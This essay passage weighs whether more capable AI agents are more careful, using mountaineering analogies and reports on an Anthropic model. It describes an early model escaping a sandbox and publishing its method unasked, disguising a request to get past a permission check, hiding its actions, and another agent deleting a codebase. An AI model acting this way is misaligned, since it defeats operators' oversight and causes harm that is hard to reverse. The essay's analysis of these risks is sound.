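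The seasoned guide's clients, on hard climbs, suffer four times as many deaths as the novice's, even if the guide takes more care on every trip. This can happen without anyone becoming less cautious, as long as the extra care is too small to make up for the harder climbs.

Anthropic lists three ways that capability makes a model riskier. A capable model can do more harm when it acts wrongly, it often uses methods that an ordinary user finds harder to follow, and users have a reason to give it more freedom and watch it less. The last two make it less likely that somebody will stop a mistake in time.

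*Scheming in the wild* makes a similar point about agents in general. If two agents are equally likely to misbehave, the one with access to critical infrastructure or large sums of money will do more damage.

The comparison shows that a more careful agent can be more dangerous, but not that Mythos Preview is. Anthropic's ranking of its models is a judgment, and there is no count of the total harm each has done. The human evidence doesn't settle the question either, since Himalayan veterans chose somewhat deadlier peaks than first-timers but died at about the same rate.

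Comparing the model to a careful guide is also generous, because earlier versions sometimes ignored explicit warnings and hid what they had done. Scope may explain why those acts did more damage, but it doesn't excuse them.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that clients can choose not to follow a guide up a mountain. They think people are more like passengers on an airliner, with AI as the engine and partly the aircraft. The difference matters for who bears the risk, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic. A client can reduce exposure by staying at home, whereas people who depend on a bank or power company may have no say in whether it uses AI agents.

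### Bodies, thrills and assigned tasks

An AI agent is probably less cautious than a climber or skier because its mistakes, such as deleting a database, can't injure or kill it. Most surgeons are careful even though the physical risk falls on their patients, so caution doesn't require danger to oneself. Developers can encourage caution by penalising harmful acts in training. But while deaths remove some reckless climbers from their sport even if nobody is monitoring them, a reckless model stays in use until someone notices and withdraws it.

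An agent also need not enjoy danger, which makes it more likely to be cautious. Zuckerman's sensation seeking describes human motives, and there is little reason to expect agents to develop them merely by becoming more skilled. The boldest agents are therefore unlikely to take up hacking for the thrill and stay long enough to become experts.

Operators set most of an agent's tasks, so it has less opportunity than a recreational climber to seek out harder ones. This reduces one source of risk but doesn't make the agent more careful at the work it gets. The agent still chooses its methods and may add steps of its own. In a test reported by Anthropic, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

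### Training that rewards outcomes

Outcome-based training rewards an agent for the result of a task, as scored by a grader. This can make the agent less cautious if a shortcut does harm that the grader doesn't detect. Suppose a grader checks only whether a program passes its tests. An agent that keeps a backup and one that deletes important files get the same reward if their programs pass, and the reckless one may finish more tasks.

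Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models try to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of other aims. It attributes most of this to a mixture of motives that did well in training, not to a coherent hidden goal. If so, training on outcomes has given agents something like a climber's desire to reach the summit. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) reports what it calls limited evidence that newer, more capable OpenAI models were more prone to harmful workarounds, perhaps because of their training.

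Marklund and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the worry about outcomes. A designer has true preferences about outcomes, *r\**, but can't write them down exactly, so the agent pursues an approximation, *r̂*. The agent knows how the world works and picks the plan that scores best on *r̂*. It may therefore foresee that a plan will be disastrous by the designer's standards and still choose it, because the disaster doesn't lower the plan's score on *r̂*.

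They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than the value of an agent acting in ignorance. To avoid this, the designer has to convey enough about the true preferences. If the designer does so in a message of k bits, then

**k ≥ I(*r\**; *r̂*)**

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the approximation reveals about the true preferences. Under their conditions, a safe objective needs so much information that no designer could practically supply it. The remedy they propose is to limit the agent's capability, and they prove that the right limit avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

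This result is the best reason to reject the premise that foresight leads to avoidance, because the agent's perfect foresight makes the outcome worse. But the result depends on the agent pursuing a fixed objective without error. Developers change an agent's objective when they find problems. Marklund and colleagues accept that this usually works, and that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless. Real agents also make errors that serve no objective.

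### Many copies of one agent

AI agents have a large advantage over people because developers can study a failure once and train it out of every copy. Each new climber has to learn about avalanches separately, and news of the Bedford crash had little lasting effect on how often other crews did a full control check. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times after seeing reckless acts, and believes the final version is much improved, though some of the tendency remains. But retraining can only correct failures that somebody has found.

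The copies also share any flaw that remains. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that agents often act faster than the people they replace, and more alike because of similar training. Speed and similarity don't make any single copy less cautious, but they change how accidents happen.

Suppose 10,000 workers each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any day, so there is about one mistake a day. If 10,000 copies of an AI agent replace them, and the agent makes mistakes only in one unusual situation that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of arising on any day and makes every copy fail, the average is still one mistake a day. But the agents have a 96% chance of getting through a whole year without any mistakes, and when the situation does arise, 10,000 happen at once. A year of perfect work by all the copies covers only 365 days on which the situation could have arisen, even though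 it looks like millions of successful tests.

Copies need not all fail together if their mistakes are partly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is a consistent tendency towards the same wrong result, and variance is inconsistency between runs. Variance made up a larger share of models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

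Larger models can make fewer random mistakes even as variance makes up a larger share of their error. If total error falls from 40 to 10 while variance's share rises from 50% to 80%, random error still falls from 20 to 8. The study also used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the training objective is itself wrong, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Marklund and colleagues describe a situation where the objective is wrong.

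Random mistakes are easier to correct, because averaging answers from several runs reduces variance in proportion to the number of runs. This works for quiz answers but seldom for an agent's actions, because an action such as deleting a database takes effect the first time.

### Uneven ability

People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and they make more when they are tired or bored. Hackaday's *AI Mistakes Are Different, and That's a Problem* (2025) reports that the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI models make entirely different kinds of mistakes, which we have less experience handling. An employer who sees a pilot land well in a crosswind can reasonably assume that the pilot also knows not to take off without fuel, but it is less safe to make the same kind of inference about an AI agent.

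AI agents are probably less cautious than people of similar skill because their abilities are uneven and they may not recognize where they are weak. An agent may be expert at breaking into a computer but poor at judging whether its instructions allow it to. Human ability is uneven too. An experienced BASE jumper may be a beginner in a wingsuit, for example, but usually knows that the wingsuit is new.

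Uneven ability also weakens the optimistic argument as a whole. Causing a catastrophe might take skill at hacking, while foreseeing its side effects might take knowledge of how hospitals work. An agent could have the first without the second, and then "great competence" would mean different things in the argument's two premises.

### Checks without the agent's consent

Airlines and hospitals had to persuade reluctant experts to use checklists, whereas a developer can withhold a password from an agent, or require human approval before it deletes anything, without the agent's agreement. These restrictions make harm less likely whether or not the agent is cautious. Being able to impose them without agreement is probably the most useful difference between agents and human professionals.

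*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes several ways to limit what an agent can do, including sandboxing, which restricts its direct effects outside its own workspace. It cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. An agent without permission to delete the code could have done so only by getting around the restriction.

Some agents do try to get around restrictions. When an automatic check in Anthropic's coding tool blocked an early version of Mythos Preview from running a process with extra permissions, the model acknowledged the block was appropriate and then tried to disguise the request. A further check stopped it. Anthropic says these checks substantially reduce the risk but won't remove it, and asks customers not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

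Such limits make an agent slower and less useful to its operator, because it has to wait for approval. Much of the caution therefore has to come from the people who decide how much freedom to give it.

### What survives from the human record

The practice of giving harder work to more skilled workers almost certainly carries over to AI agents, because it depends on the companies assigning the work and requires no human motive in the agent. It also seems to have room to increase. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, says that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. As operators close that gap, agents will get longer and more consequential tasks even if the models stop improving.

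Users may also relax their checks after repeated success, which resembles the normalization of deviance. The Decoder reports that, in the same study, new users of Anthropic's coding tool let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They may have replaced routine approval with closer attention at important moments, as a good supervisor would.

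The evidence shows that experienced users give the agent more freedom, but this could have explanations other than trust. According to the Greek Courier, the tool asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have changed a setting they disliked. Wary users may also have given up the tool early, a survivor effect that would make the remaining users look more trusting. The evidence doesn't show that experienced users have become careless.

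Misjudged ability carries over in part, since tests have found models overconfident about their chances of success. Sensation seeking, self-selection by the agent and boredom after decades of the same work probably don't carry over. There is also little evidence that agents take less care because they are skilled, as drivers do when they have better brakes, though users might take less care when their agent is skilled.

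### Whether people will supply the caution

The most persuasive optimistic reply relies on human control rather than on capable agents being careful by nature. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. If so, operators can add checks as they assign harder work, and total harm need not rise even if the agents are no more cautious.

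The pessimistic reply is that people may supervise badly. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training pushed the model towards the sexually explicit text it should have avoided. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* predicts that people will treat every year without a disaster as evidence that none is coming, and that some will become less careful.

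Both replies imply that the outcome depends more on operators than on how intelligent the agents become. Operators are people, so the human evidence applies to them more directly. It suggests that they will need enforced checks to stay careful through a long run of success. It also gives some hope, since airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious.
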